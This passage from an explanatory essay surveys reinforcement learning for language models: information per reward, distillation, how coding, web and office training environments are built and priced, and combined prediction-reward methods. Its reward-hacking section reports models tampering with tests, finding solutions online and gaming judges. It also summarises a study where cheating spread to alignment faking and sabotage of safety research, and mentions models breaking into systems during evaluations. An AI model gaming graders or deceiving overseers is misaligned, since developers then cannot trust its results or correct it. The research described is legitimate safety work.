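The gap widens as attempts get longer. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model gets about 3 bits of information from each token of text during most of pretraining. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward that carries at most one bit, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a skilled person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an attempt needs about a million tokens. Pretraining would then provide on the order of a million times more information for the same amount of computing.

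Ord reconciles this with the success of RL by distinguishing depth from breadth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, so a model that improves on one test has usually improved at many other things. RL, he suggests, can take a model very far on the tasks it rewards but will bring fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. (Ord also draws conclusions about the cost of scaling up RL, which a later section takes up.)

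The results for Olmo 3 fit this hypothesis, since RL improved its instruction following far more than its broad knowledge. But one would also expect any narrow training to lower factual recall, as happened here, so these scores do not show that a shortage of information was the cause.

Ord notes several limits of his calculation. It gives the most a model could learn, not what it does learn. Rewards for partial success could carry more than one bit. Some information is also much more useful than other information. Success at a task nearly always matters, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum is of little use to anyone.

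### Training with very small adapters

If RL conveys so little information, a model should be able to store what it learns in very few weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them:

new matrix = original matrix + constant × B × A

At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

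An AI developer trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the model could receive at most about 320,000 bits. Training only a rank-1 adapter, which had about 3 million weights, reached the same accuracy as training all 8 billion of the model's weights. A larger test with another model and harder problems gave similar results, and the adapted models also learned to write longer solutions and check their work. But in supervised fine-tuning, small adapters did worse than full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

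Ord's argument predicts this result, but the test is loose because the smallest adapter had almost ten times as many weights as the run had bits, and each weight can hold more than one bit. Measuring how much information RL stores would have required shrinking the adapter until it failed. The result also fits a different explanation, that RL needs only a small adjustment because the base model already has most of the ability.

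### Why a few bits can be enough

The main reply to Ord is that his count is right but his conclusion does not follow, because most of the bits in a text concern phrasing and other details that do not affect whether an answer is correct. A pass or fail carries very little information, but all of it concerns the task. RL can therefore produce gains within tens of updates, far too few for pretraining to achieve much.

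For example, suppose a model solves 10 per cent of problems with a careful method that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and the rest with a hasty method that succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Its pass rate is 26 per cent. In a batch of 512 attempts, about 41 of the 51 careful attempts and 92 of the 461 hasty ones would pass. Careful attempts have an average advantage of about +1.2, while the average for hasty ones is slightly negative. If training shifts the model entirely to the careful method, its pass rate rises to 80 per cent. The model has learned only one preference, and ten updates of this size could provide up to 5,120 bits for learning it.

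R1-Zero is strong evidence that small amounts of information can have large effects. Its 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or about two thirds of a megabyte. By Ord's figure of 3 bits per token, the base model's pretraining had offered roughly eight million times as much. Yet training on those 5.3 million attempts raised the share of AIME problems the model solved from about a sixth to more than three quarters. The experiments that swapped tokens between models also support this, since a few changed choices accounted for most of the improvement.

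This shows that bits per token are a poor guide to how quickly a model will improve at a particular task. It does not refute Ord, who also expects large gains on rewarded tasks. The careful-method example depends on the model already using that method some of the time. A later section discusses whether RL can go beyond such cases.

Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts gives every token a loss, as pretraining does, but the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is which attempts passed. The first update is the same as a policy-gradient update with rewards of 1 and 0 and no subtraction of the mean. Defenders of RL say that this fine-tuning still works less well than RL, and they conclude that the number of scored tokens does not matter. This argument for the reply is less convincing, because the comparison shows little about what a model could learn from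 a signal that brings new information on every token.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation provides such a signal. A student model makes an attempt, and a stronger model, the teacher, reads it and gives a probability for each token the student wrote. Each token then has its own reward:

reward = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains the sign of this reward. It is positive if the teacher was more likely than the student to write that token, and negative if the teacher was less likely. Here are some illustrative values, in bits:

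| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "so" | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1 |
| "17", a wrong result | 1/2 | 1/16 | −3 |

If the attempt fails, GRPO gives all three tokens the same negative advantage, while the teacher scores each token separately, and those scores show where the mistake is. Ordinary distillation also scores every token, but it trains the student to copy text the teacher wrote, so it does not show the student how to continue from its own errors.

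*DIAL-OPD* (2026) explains that the update has the same form as a policy gradient. An attempt of 10,000 tokens yields 10,000 scores, although many will be close to zero where the two models agree. The shortage of information therefore comes from pass/fail rewards, not from policy-gradient training in general.

More scores do not guarantee better learning. According to *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026), adding up the rewards for all the later tokens, as the full policy-gradient formula requires, favours certain answer lengths and makes the updates noisy. The most common version, which *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) uses, includes only each token's own reward, but the estimate still depends on the one token the student happened to write. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) instead compares the probabilities of 16 likely tokens at each position, since comparing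 the whole vocabulary would take too much memory. The learning signal can also vanish, which is the failure the title refers to.

The method also rewards agreement with the teacher, whether or not the answer is correct. *Muted Distillation* (2026) notes that the method penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not, but not for dropping some of the teacher's approaches, so a student can end up with a narrower range of solutions than its teacher. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how developers can combine several teachers, each a specialist in one subject, but each teacher must already be good at its subject. When no stronger model exists, the developer has to use a reward from the task instead.

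## What an RL environment is and how it is built

An RL environment is where a model attempts the tasks it is rewarded for completing. It consists of the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files, software or simulated world that those actions affect. Each task has a prompt, which tells the model what to achieve, and a grader, which scores the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter in January 2026, use the terms this way but note that usage varies. Some people apply "environment" to a single container (an isolated software system) with one task in it, and others to a whole collection. Many mathematics problems need no environment, because the model only has to write an answer.

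### One coding task

The table below breaks down a task on Element Web, a chat program, from *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026). Mehta and Chen work at Surge AI, which sells training tasks. They used this task to test a model, but their training tasks had the same format.

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The program's code at a fixed commit, meaning one saved version |
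| Actions | Reading and editing files, and running commands |
| Prompt | A request to read a server's login settings from a particular entry |
| Hidden tests | Some that fail on the original code and should pass after the change, and some that already pass and should keep passing |
| Reward | 1 if every hidden test passes, otherwise 0 |

The fixed commit gives every attempt the same starting point. The hidden tests check behaviour that the program's own tests do not cover. Before Mehta and Chen trained it, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super looked up the entry under the wrong name, ran the existing tests, and reported that the change worked. Two hidden tests then failed, so in training this attempt would have received no reward.

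After RL on coding tasks, the model made the same mistake, but it then wrote a temporary test, saw it fail, and corrected the name. The model was not rewarded specifically for writing tests. It is more likely to catch such a mistake when it writes one, which is probably why the habit became more common. On SWE-bench Pro V2, a public coding benchmark, the share of attempts in which the model created its own test or scratch file rose from 14 to 33 per cent.

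Running such tasks takes a lot of supporting software. NVIDIA's technical report on an earlier model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), describes a system that runs hundreds of attempts at once. For each attempt, the system starts a container with the code, lets the model work for a limited number of turns, extracts its changes and runs the tests. The containers shared memory and processes with the machines they ran on, so the wrong command could have shut down the training run. NVIDIA's engineers therefore blocked dangerous commands and added a program that stopped processes using too much memory.

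Developers can collect coding tasks automatically. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes one public collection, SWE-rebench, whose creators started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. They kept changes that programmers had accepted and that added or altered tests. A language model worked out how to install each program, and software then ran the tests with and without the human programmer's change. A task counted as valid only if at least one test failed without the change, all the failing tests passed with it, and the change broke nothing that had worked before. This left 21,336 tasks, under 5 per cent of the original number.

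Another method inserts bugs into working code and keeps those that break at least one existing test. This produces more tasks, but the bugs may be less like those programmers make.

### Websites, spreadsheets and simulated companies

Other environments differ mainly in what the model can see and do, and in what the grader checks. The website and spreadsheet examples here come from Barber and Denain.

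| Task | What the model works with | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | Files and a command line | Hidden tests |
| Find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb | A structured description of each page; clicks and typing | The final answer |
| Make a table of revenue by region | A copy of a spreadsheet program | The table, against a reference solution |
| Handle a request in a simulated company | Mail, chat, calendar and files | A list of requirements and prohibitions |

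A copy of a website can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one. But the copy has to work properly, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers use AI to produce buggy websites that are useless for training.

The wording of a task can matter as much as the software. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports on Calendar Gym, an environment for scheduling meetings. Agents succeeded about 90 per cent of the time when the prompt gave the exact identifier of each calendar, and about 40 per cent of the time when it described the calendars in ordinary language. A developer who wrote only prompts with exact identifiers would leave out much of what makes the job difficult.

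### Rubrics and model judges

No simple test can check a business letter or an analysis of a long report. For this kind of work, experts write a rubric, which is a list of requirements, and a language model judges whether the answer meets each one. Mehta and Chen used this reward for two of their five datasets:

reward = (c + 0.5 × a) / 1.5

Here c is the share of requirements met, and a is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. With ten requirements, an answer that meets eight earns 0.53, one that meets nine earns 0.60, and one that meets all ten earns 1. Meeting the last remaining requirement adds six times as much reward as meeting any earlier one, so the reward strongly favours complete answers while still giving partial credit.

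For tasks in a simulated company, the rubric also lists what must not change. Breaking one of these prohibitions reduces the reward to zero or below. This penalty seems to have affected how the model worked. In one test on a different set of office tasks, the model was asked to send account statements according to company policy, and a message in the inbox set a minimum balance. The trained model read the message first, while the untrained model never opened the inbox and sent a statement to a client below the minimum.

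Mehta and Chen also tested a model trained only on questions about PDF documents, with no prohibitions in the reward. It completed more office tasks than before, but the share in which it broke at least one rule rose from 34.7 to 40.0 per cent. For the model trained on company tasks, that share fell from 37.3 to 32.5 per cent. The two datasets also differed in other ways, so the prohibitions may not fully explain the difference.

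Experts make mistakes in rubrics too. An audit by AI models of the rubrics for GDP.pdf, Surge AI's test of document reasoning, flagged 49 requirements as faulty and 27 as needing a clearer instruction. With the corrected rubrics, the trained model's score rose from 24.2 to 31.0 per cent.

A model can also learn what its judge prefers. The largest gain Mehta and Chen report is on GDP.pdf, from 10.4 to 24.2 per cent with the original rubrics. Training and testing used the same judge with the same instructions, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this judge accepts. Their results on following complex instructions are more convincing in this respect, because a different model judged those tests and the score still rose by 8.2 points.

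### What environments cover and what they cost

Mathematics and code came first because their answers are easy to check. By January 2026, Barber and Denain's interviewees expected the fastest growth in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, and for longer tasks that involve several programs. Coding remained in high demand, but some thought that mathematics was shrinking, partly because training on it improved other abilities less.

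| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supply contract | Often hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a quarter |
| Computing used to train on one task | About $2,400 |

The website price comes from Kourabi and Patel, who also report that OpenAI had bought hundreds of such copies. The computing figure is an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments. If the estimate is roughly right, training on a task costs more than buying it, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more money than it saves. Suppliers charge four to five times as much for exclusive use.

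The news outlet The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The comparison is rough because the figures are for different companies and Anthropic's was only a plan under discussion.

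Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 new companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Older data suppliers such as Surge AI and Mercor also sell environments, and AI laboratories build their own. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them. One worry was that contractors would have language models write the tasks.

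### Matching tasks to the model

Since GRPO learns nothing from a task that the model always solves or never solves, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

chance = 1 − (1 − pass rate)ⁿ

The chance that 64 attempts include at least one success is 73 per cent when the pass rate is 2 per cent, but only 6 per cent when it is 0.1 per cent. The next table gives the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure.

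| Pass rate | Group of 16 attempts | Group of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 99.7% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 15% | 47% |

NVIDIA used 16 attempts per task for much of its RL training of both Nemotron models. If a model passes a task 2 per cent of the time, nearly three quarters of its groups of 16 attempts would produce no update. The lowest useful pass rate therefore depends on how many attempts a developer can run per task.

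A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible, for example because the hidden tests require something the prompt leaves out. Suppliers can rule this out by having a person solve the task without seeing the solution. If the task is solvable, it can be worth keeping, because the model may start to solve it after learning from easier ones. One interviewee suggested a mix of tasks with starting pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 per cent, and thought that developers might drop a task once its pass rate reached about 70 per cent.

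At a 70 per cent success rate, almost every group still contains both successes and failures, so the task still produces updates. The more likely reason to retire it is that the model has more to gain from a harder one.

Developers have to measure pass rates again for each model. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA removed prompts that the model always answered correctly after supervised fine-tuning, then ordered the rest by difficulty. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that, for the successor model, NVIDIA measured the difficulty of long tasks on the exact version that would start that stage of training. Each attempt at these tasks could take up to two hours, so unproductive groups waste especially large amounts of time. To teach the use of image tools, such as zooming in, NVIDIA kept only questions that were almost impossible to answer correctly without the tools.

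### Generated environments and shared standards

Language models can also write environments. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used them to build 191 environments with about 7,000 tasks. A model read existing task collections and inferred what kind of system each task would need, such as an online shop or a booking service. It then wrote each system as a Python program with data, rules and an average of 19 tools.

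To find faulty programs, Song and colleagues had one model call the tools at random, sometimes with requests that should fail, such as one to delete a nonexistent file. Another model read the code and checked whether each result was right. After 100 rounds, the researchers discarded programs that had behaved correctly less than 85 per cent of the time.

For each task, a model wrote starting data, a request, and short functions that inspected the data after an attempt. If a customer wanted to cancel one order and change the address on another, one function might check the cancellation and another the address. The reward was the share of functions that returned "true". A model attempting the task could therefore earn the full reward by any route that led to the right result.

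Each environment cost about $1 in language model fees, and each task about $0.06. At those rates, the whole collection would cost around $640, while 7,000 tasks at the lowest price in Barber and Denain's interviews would cost $1.4 million. The $640 excludes the researchers' work, and the two sets of tasks may differ in quality.

The generated tasks were still useful for training. On a test of tool use over several turns, supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's attempts raised Qwen3-8B's score from 28.9 to 37.0 per cent, and RL after the fine-tuning raised it to 41.9. RL alone raised it from 28.9 to 37.6. The smallest model (1.7 billion weights) gained only 2.4 points from RL alone, probably because it found fewer good solutions to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning worked about as well on the half of the environments least like those in the test as on the half most like them, which suggests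 that the models learned general habits of using tools.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their invented business rules may differ from real ones, and that their environments leave out slow connections and other faults of real systems. Language models wrote the programs, the tasks and the checks, so they could have repeated the same misunderstanding in all three.

Other developers generate only the tasks. NVIDIA, for example, built a finance environment on real company filings. A language model wrote the questions, and repeated attempts by models helped verify the answers.

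Shared standards make it easier to reuse an environment with different training software. In OpenEnv, an open standard, a training program sends every environment the same basic commands. "Reset" starts an attempt, "step" submits an action and returns the result with any reward, and "state" returns the current situation. The same training program can therefore run a word game and a calendar, but developers still have to write the rules and scoring for each.

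### The environments behind one open model

*Nemotron 3 Super* describes a large set of environments in unusual detail. NVIDIA trained the model in 21 environments with 37 datasets, covering mathematics, code, science, chat, puzzles, long documents and tool use. One environment trained the model to resist attempts to trick it into giving unsafe answers, and another trained it to stop refusing harmless requests.

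NVIDIA trained on all 21 together because training on one at a time made the model much worse at other things. Mehta and Chen trained on one dataset at a time and report few drops in performance, but this does not contradict NVIDIA's result, because they trained only small adapters and tested each one mostly on its own subject.

NVIDIA trained the model to work on whole code repositories in a separate stage, because those attempts took much longer. It also varied the set of tools the model worked with. Mehta and Chen's results suggest why this is useful. Their coding model gained 6.3 points on a test of command-line work when it used the tools from its training. With a different set of tools it gained only 1.6 points, and that smaller gain could be due to chance.

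*Introducing Nemotron 3 Super*, by NVIDIA, reports about 1.2 million attempts during training. That is enough for about 290 updates at the main stage's rate of 4,096 attempts per update. NVIDIA planned to release only about 10 of the 37 datasets, so other researchers can study the method but cannot fully repeat it.

### Reward hacking

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. For example, a model might find the solution to a coding task online, or look in the project's history for the later commit that fixed the bug, and so pass every test without learning to fix bugs itself.

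RL can make a rare trick common. Suppose a model tampers with the tests in 1 per cent of its attempts, which always works, and honestly solves the task in 2 per cent of the others. About a third of the attempts that pass are then hacks, and GRPO reinforces them as strongly as the honest solutions. If the model could honestly solve the task half the time, only 2 per cent of the passing attempts would be hacks. A flaw in the grader therefore does the most damage on difficult tasks, which are also the ones developers need as models improve. (These figures are illustrative.)

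Builders try to close off each shortcut. Mehta and Chen's environments include these safeguards:

| Possible shortcut | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Finding the solution online | No network access during coding tasks |
| Tampering with the tests, or writing code that passes only the visible ones | Hidden tests, run in a fresh copy of the system |
| Claiming in the answer to have met a requirement | An instruction to the judge that such claims are not evidence |
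| Giving two different values in the hope that one is right | No reward for hedged answers |
| Completing the request by changing something else | A reward of zero or below |

Suppliers rarely get a grader right the first time, and one founder described many rounds of checking for hacks. A model can also find a shortcut that nobody thought of as cheating. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an environment where a model had to draw a pelican on a bicycle. The grader rewarded bicycle-like shapes, so the score could rise without the model learning to draw the bird. Adding a judge that looked at the picture did not help, because its scores gave the model too little to learn from.

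Training can also go wrong when a grader breaks down. In a project that trained a model to paint with code, the software gave a score of zero whenever the grader was unavailable or the picture took too long to produce. Training would then have pushed the model away from paintings that might have been good. The developer fixed this by leaving those attempts out of the group used for training.

Reward hacking may also affect how a model behaves outside the task. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on coding tasks, through synthetic documents or the prompt, then trained it by RL in real coding environments they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals,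 pretend to be aligned and sometimes try to sabotage AI safety research, although training had not rewarded these other behaviors.

This resembles the emergent misalignment that other researchers produced by fine-tuning models on insecure code, but here the harmful behaviour developed from rewards in environments Anthropic had used to train its own models. MacDiarmid and colleagues had chosen tasks that could be hacked and told the model about the hacks, so the experiment shows that hacking can lead to wider misconduct but does not measure how often this happens in normal training. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during evaluations, though this does not establish that reward hacking in training was the cause.

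Ordinary safety training only partly repaired Anthropic's experimental model, which behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Preventing the hacks, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting all worked. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared, as the persona account would predict. This method does not make the model better at the task, so developers still need graders that are hard to cheat.

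## Training that combines prediction and reward

Most training recipes keep prediction and reward in separate stages, as Olmo 3's did. But both signals work by making tokens more or less probable, so developers can also combine them. The table lists four methods.

| Method | What goes in | What training optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | Selected text, such as worked solutions | The probability of each next token, before RL starts |
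| Reinforcement pretraining | Ordinary text | Reasoning that helps the model predict the next token |
| Prediction during RL | An agent's attempts, including what the software returned | The task reward, plus the probability of the software's output |
| Reuse of successful attempts | Attempts that passed a grader | The probability of each token in those attempts |

### Midtraining before RL

RL needs a model that sometimes succeeds, because a group of attempts that all fail produces no update. Midtraining can raise the pass rate before RL starts, through next-token prediction on text that resembles the tasks.

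Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) investigated in *OctoThinker* why RL works much better on some base models than on others. They gave the same RL training to two models with about 3 billion weights, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2, using about 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5 improved on both easy and hard tests, and its answers grew steadily longer. Llama 3.2 barely improved and got worse at school mathematics. It typically began with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

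The researchers then trained Llama on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages before RL. Two corpora, FineMath-4plus and MegaMath-Web-Pro, raised the base model's test scores by similar amounts, but only MegaMath-Web-Pro led to large gains during RL. Similarly, models with 70 and 100 billion tokens of midtraining scored about the same before RL, but the one with 100 billion did better afterwards. Test scores before RL therefore don't fully measure how well midtraining has prepared a model for it.

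The full recipe used 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages, followed by 20 billion that included long worked solutions. It raised Llama's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 7.4 to 25.8 per cent. If every problem had the average pass rate, the share of groups of 16 attempts with both a success and a failure would rise from 71 to 99 per cent. After RL, the model performed about as well as a Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

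The comparison with the original Llama is unequal because midtraining took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate, and the original model received no extra training to match. The comparisons between corpora are fairer because each used 20 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues ran RL only on models with 1 and 3 billion weights, but larger models gain from midtraining too, as Olmo 3 32B did in mathematics. Some of the worked solutions came from DeepSeek's reasoning models, so Llama was partly learning from models that had already benefited from RL.

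### Cross-entropy as a reward for the true token

Developers can also prepare a model for RL by changing the pretraining loss. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary next-token prediction is a special case of RL in which each attempt is one token long.

Suppose the model picks a token according to its own probabilities and earns a reward only if it picks the true next token, which has probability p. The policy-gradient formula averages the reward times the slope of the log probability over every token the model might pick. All the other tokens earn zero, so one term remains:

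average update = p × reward × slope of log p

If the reward is 1/p, the first two factors cancel. What remains is the slope of log p, which is exactly the cross-entropy update.

For a true token with a probability of 1/64, the reward would be 64. The model would pick that token only about once in 64 tries, but the corpus already contains it, so the software can calculate the average update without sampling. With a fixed reward of 1, the average update would be 64 times smaller.

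Wu and colleagues then add an adjustable number, β, to the reward:

reward = (1/p)^((1 − p)^β)

When β is zero, this is ordinary cross-entropy. A negative β raises the reward and concentrates more probability on the true token, which the paper calls precision. A positive β lowers the reward and leaves more probability for alternatives, which it calls diversity.

| Probability of the true token | Reward, β = −0.25 | Reward, β = 0 | Reward, β = 0.5 |
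|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 65.1 | 64 | 61.9 |
| 1/2 | 2.28 | 2 | 1.63 |
| 0.9 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 1.03 |

Another version keeps the ordinary reward for the true token but adds a penalty of 0.1 for every wrong token outside the model's 100 most probable predictions.

The researchers pretrained models on 500 billion tokens with each version of the reward, midtrained them on another 100 billion, and then gave them 1,000 steps of the same RL in mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on six tests, in per cent. The two larger models use only 0.5 billion and 1 billion of their weights for each token.

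| Model | Ordinary cross-entropy | Precision (β = −0.25) | Diversity (β = 0.5) | Penalty on unlikely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 20.5 | 21.3 | 21.4 | 21.3 |
| 10 billion weights | 14.4 | 16.2 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| 20 billion weights | 34.8 | 36.1 | 32.4 | 36.0 |

(Some individual test scores for the 20-billion-weight precision model appear to be misprinted, so the table uses the published averages.)

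Once RL began, the diversity models' predictions narrowed quickly and their answers became much shorter, although more varied predictions might be expected to help a model explore and find more solutions. The precision models scored 0.9 to 1.8 points higher than models trained with ordinary cross-entropy, using the same amount of text and hardly any extra computing. These gains are small, and in the 4-billion-weight model diversity did just as well. The evidence for precision over diversity therefore comes only from the other two models, which are also small by current standards.

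### Rewarding reasoning that improves prediction

In reinforcement pretraining, the model writes out some reasoning before it predicts the next token, whereas cross-entropy scores a prediction that the model makes immediately. The reward depends on how well the model predicts the token. Any text can supply the tasks, because it already contains the answers.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, give a reward of 1 if the model's prediction matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a method from NVIDIA, instead reward the improvement that the reasoning brings:

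reward = log(probability of the true token after reasoning) − log(probability without reasoning)

Suppose a text reads "Water boils at 100 degrees", and without reasoning the model gives "100" a probability of 1/4. The two rewards would then treat three pieces of reasoning as follows:

| Probability of "100" after reasoning | Reward for a match, on average | Reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|
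| 1/2 | 0.5 | +1 bit |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.125 | −1 bit |

The difference matters most for unlikely tokens. Under RLP, reasoning that raises a token's probability from 1/1,024 to 1/64 earns a reward of 4 bits every time. If only matches were rewarded, the same reasoning would earn a reward once in 64 attempts on average, so 88 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain no match and produce no update.

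A reward for improvement may be easier to exploit. Dong and colleagues note that models trained with an earlier method of this kind tended to repeat the target token in their reasoning, which raised its probability without explaining anything. RLP calculates the "without reasoning" probability with a slowly updated copy of the model, partly to discourage such exploits. A copy that never changed would soon be too weak a comparison, but updating it as fast as the model would shrink the reward towards zero.

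Dong and colleagues tested their method on a model with 14 billion weights that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The training text came from 4,428 competition problems and their solutions, and a smaller model filtered out the tokens that were easy to predict. Covering about 256,000 tokens of this text took at least 2 million attempts, each up to 8,192 tokens long. A single pretraining update for Olmo 3 32B covered about 33 times as much text.

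On the hardest tokens in unseen solutions, the trained model predicted 23.8 per cent correctly. The original model predicted 20.4 per cent correctly without reasoning, but only 1.4 per cent when it reasoned first, so much of the training probably taught it the unfamiliar task of reasoning before predicting a token.

The training also helped with ordinary problems. After a short further round of RL, the model solved 58.3 per cent of 200 test questions, compared with 52.7 per cent for the original model after the same round. A third model, trained on the same solutions by ordinary next-token prediction, reached 13.0 per cent. This third model is a weak baseline, because imitating short human solutions probably made it less likely to reason at length. Dong and colleagues report no baseline trained with the same amount of computing, and acknowledge that they used mostly mathematical text and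 did not start from an ordinary base model.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues started from base models and included a baseline that used the same amount of computing. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's average scores on mathematics and science tests after further training on the same collection of reasoning problems.

| Further training | Tokens of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2% |
| Next-token prediction, same amount of text | 170 million | 35.0% |
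| Next-token prediction, same computing | 6 billion | 38.0% |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.4% |

RLP needs much more computing per token of text because the model writes 16 pieces of reasoning, each up to 2,048 tokens long, for every token it predicts. The model can write nearly 33,000 tokens to learn from one, so the researchers trained on only one randomly chosen token per document. RLP needed long reasoning to work in their tests. When they limited the reasoning to 64 tokens, the average score fell to 11.5 per cent, far below the model's score before RLP training.

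RLP also worked on ordinary web pages, where the average score was 42.1 per cent. This suggests the method does not depend on text that already contains worked reasoning.

Post-training removed most of RLP's advantage in a 12-billion-weight model. Before post-training, the model averaged 61.3 per cent with RLP, compared with 42.8 per cent for a version that had about 200 billion more tokens of ordinary pretraining. After both went through the same supervised fine-tuning and RL, the gap shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8, so these later stages may teach much of what RLP does. For the 1.7-billion-weight model, RLP kept a 2.6-point lead over next-token prediction after post-training, but the comparison matched the two methods on text, not computing. The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion weights.

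The NVIDIA researchers also compared the two rewards on the 1.7-billion-weight model. With the same amount of computing, RLP averaged 42.9 per cent and the reward for matches averaged 35.7 per cent. It isn't clear that the finer reward explains the gap, because Dong and colleagues had found that giving partial credit for wrong predictions made little difference. However, their partial credit did not measure whether the reasoning had helped.

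*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes a related method in which the model predicts the next segment of text instead of the next token.

### Predicting what the environment returns

When an agent works in a terminal, it writes commands and the terminal returns file listings, error messages and test results. The model reads this output, but GRPO does not train the model to predict it. Even a group of failed attempts may contain thousands of tokens that show how the system responds to commands.

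Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, add the missing prediction loss:

loss = GRPO loss on the agent's tokens + 0.05 × average surprisal of the terminal's output

Suppose an agent tries to open a file in the wrong folder and receives an error. GRPO might train the model only on the fact that the whole attempt failed. ECHO also trains the model to predict that error message after that command, which teaches it what the command does. The model already calculates the probabilities of the terminal's output when it processes the attempt, so ECHO needs no extra attempts and almost no extra computation.

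The researchers trained models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights on 8,770 terminal tasks for 500 steps on eight processors. Some runs used GRPO alone and others used ECHO, with otherwise identical settings. The table shows the share of successful attempts on TerminalBench-2.0, a public test with 89 tasks.

| Starting model | Before RL | After GRPO | After ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
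| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 5.6% | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.3% | 5.2% | 10.8% |

ECHO roughly doubled the success rate for two of the three models, but from a very low level. With five attempts per task, the 8-billion-weight model went from 12 successes to 23, and the fine-tuned version went from 34 to 35. The results on 100 unseen tasks similar to those in training are more convincing, because all three models scored 5 to 10 points higher with ECHO than with GRPO alone.

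ECHO also made the models better at predicting terminal output. The 14-billion-weight model was tested on output from attempts by a different, larger model. ECHO cut the loss from 0.24 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, and from 0.39 to 0.31 on less familiar ones. GRPO alone barely changed this loss, though it improved the success rate.

Putting too much weight on prediction can make an agent worse at its task. When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the prediction weight from 0.05 to 0.2, some runs collapsed into attempts whose terminal output was easy to predict but no longer useful. Unlike a model trained on a fixed corpus, an agent can lower its prediction loss by choosing commands with predictable output.

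The researchers also trained their best 8-billion-weight model without the reward, only to predict the terminal's responses to the model's commands. At the best point in each run, its success rate had risen by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks and 5.2 points on a set of mixed terminal tasks, but had fallen by 3.9 points on a third set. For the two sets that improved, the researchers had first discarded attempts with malformed commands. They suggest that prediction helps most when the terminal's output directly shows what the agent should do next, as a Python error message often does.

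### Turning successful attempts into training text

A developer can also save the attempts that pass a grader and use them as text for next-token prediction. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a simple version called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The model answers a set of questions, the software discards every attempt with a reward of zero, and the model trains on the rest.

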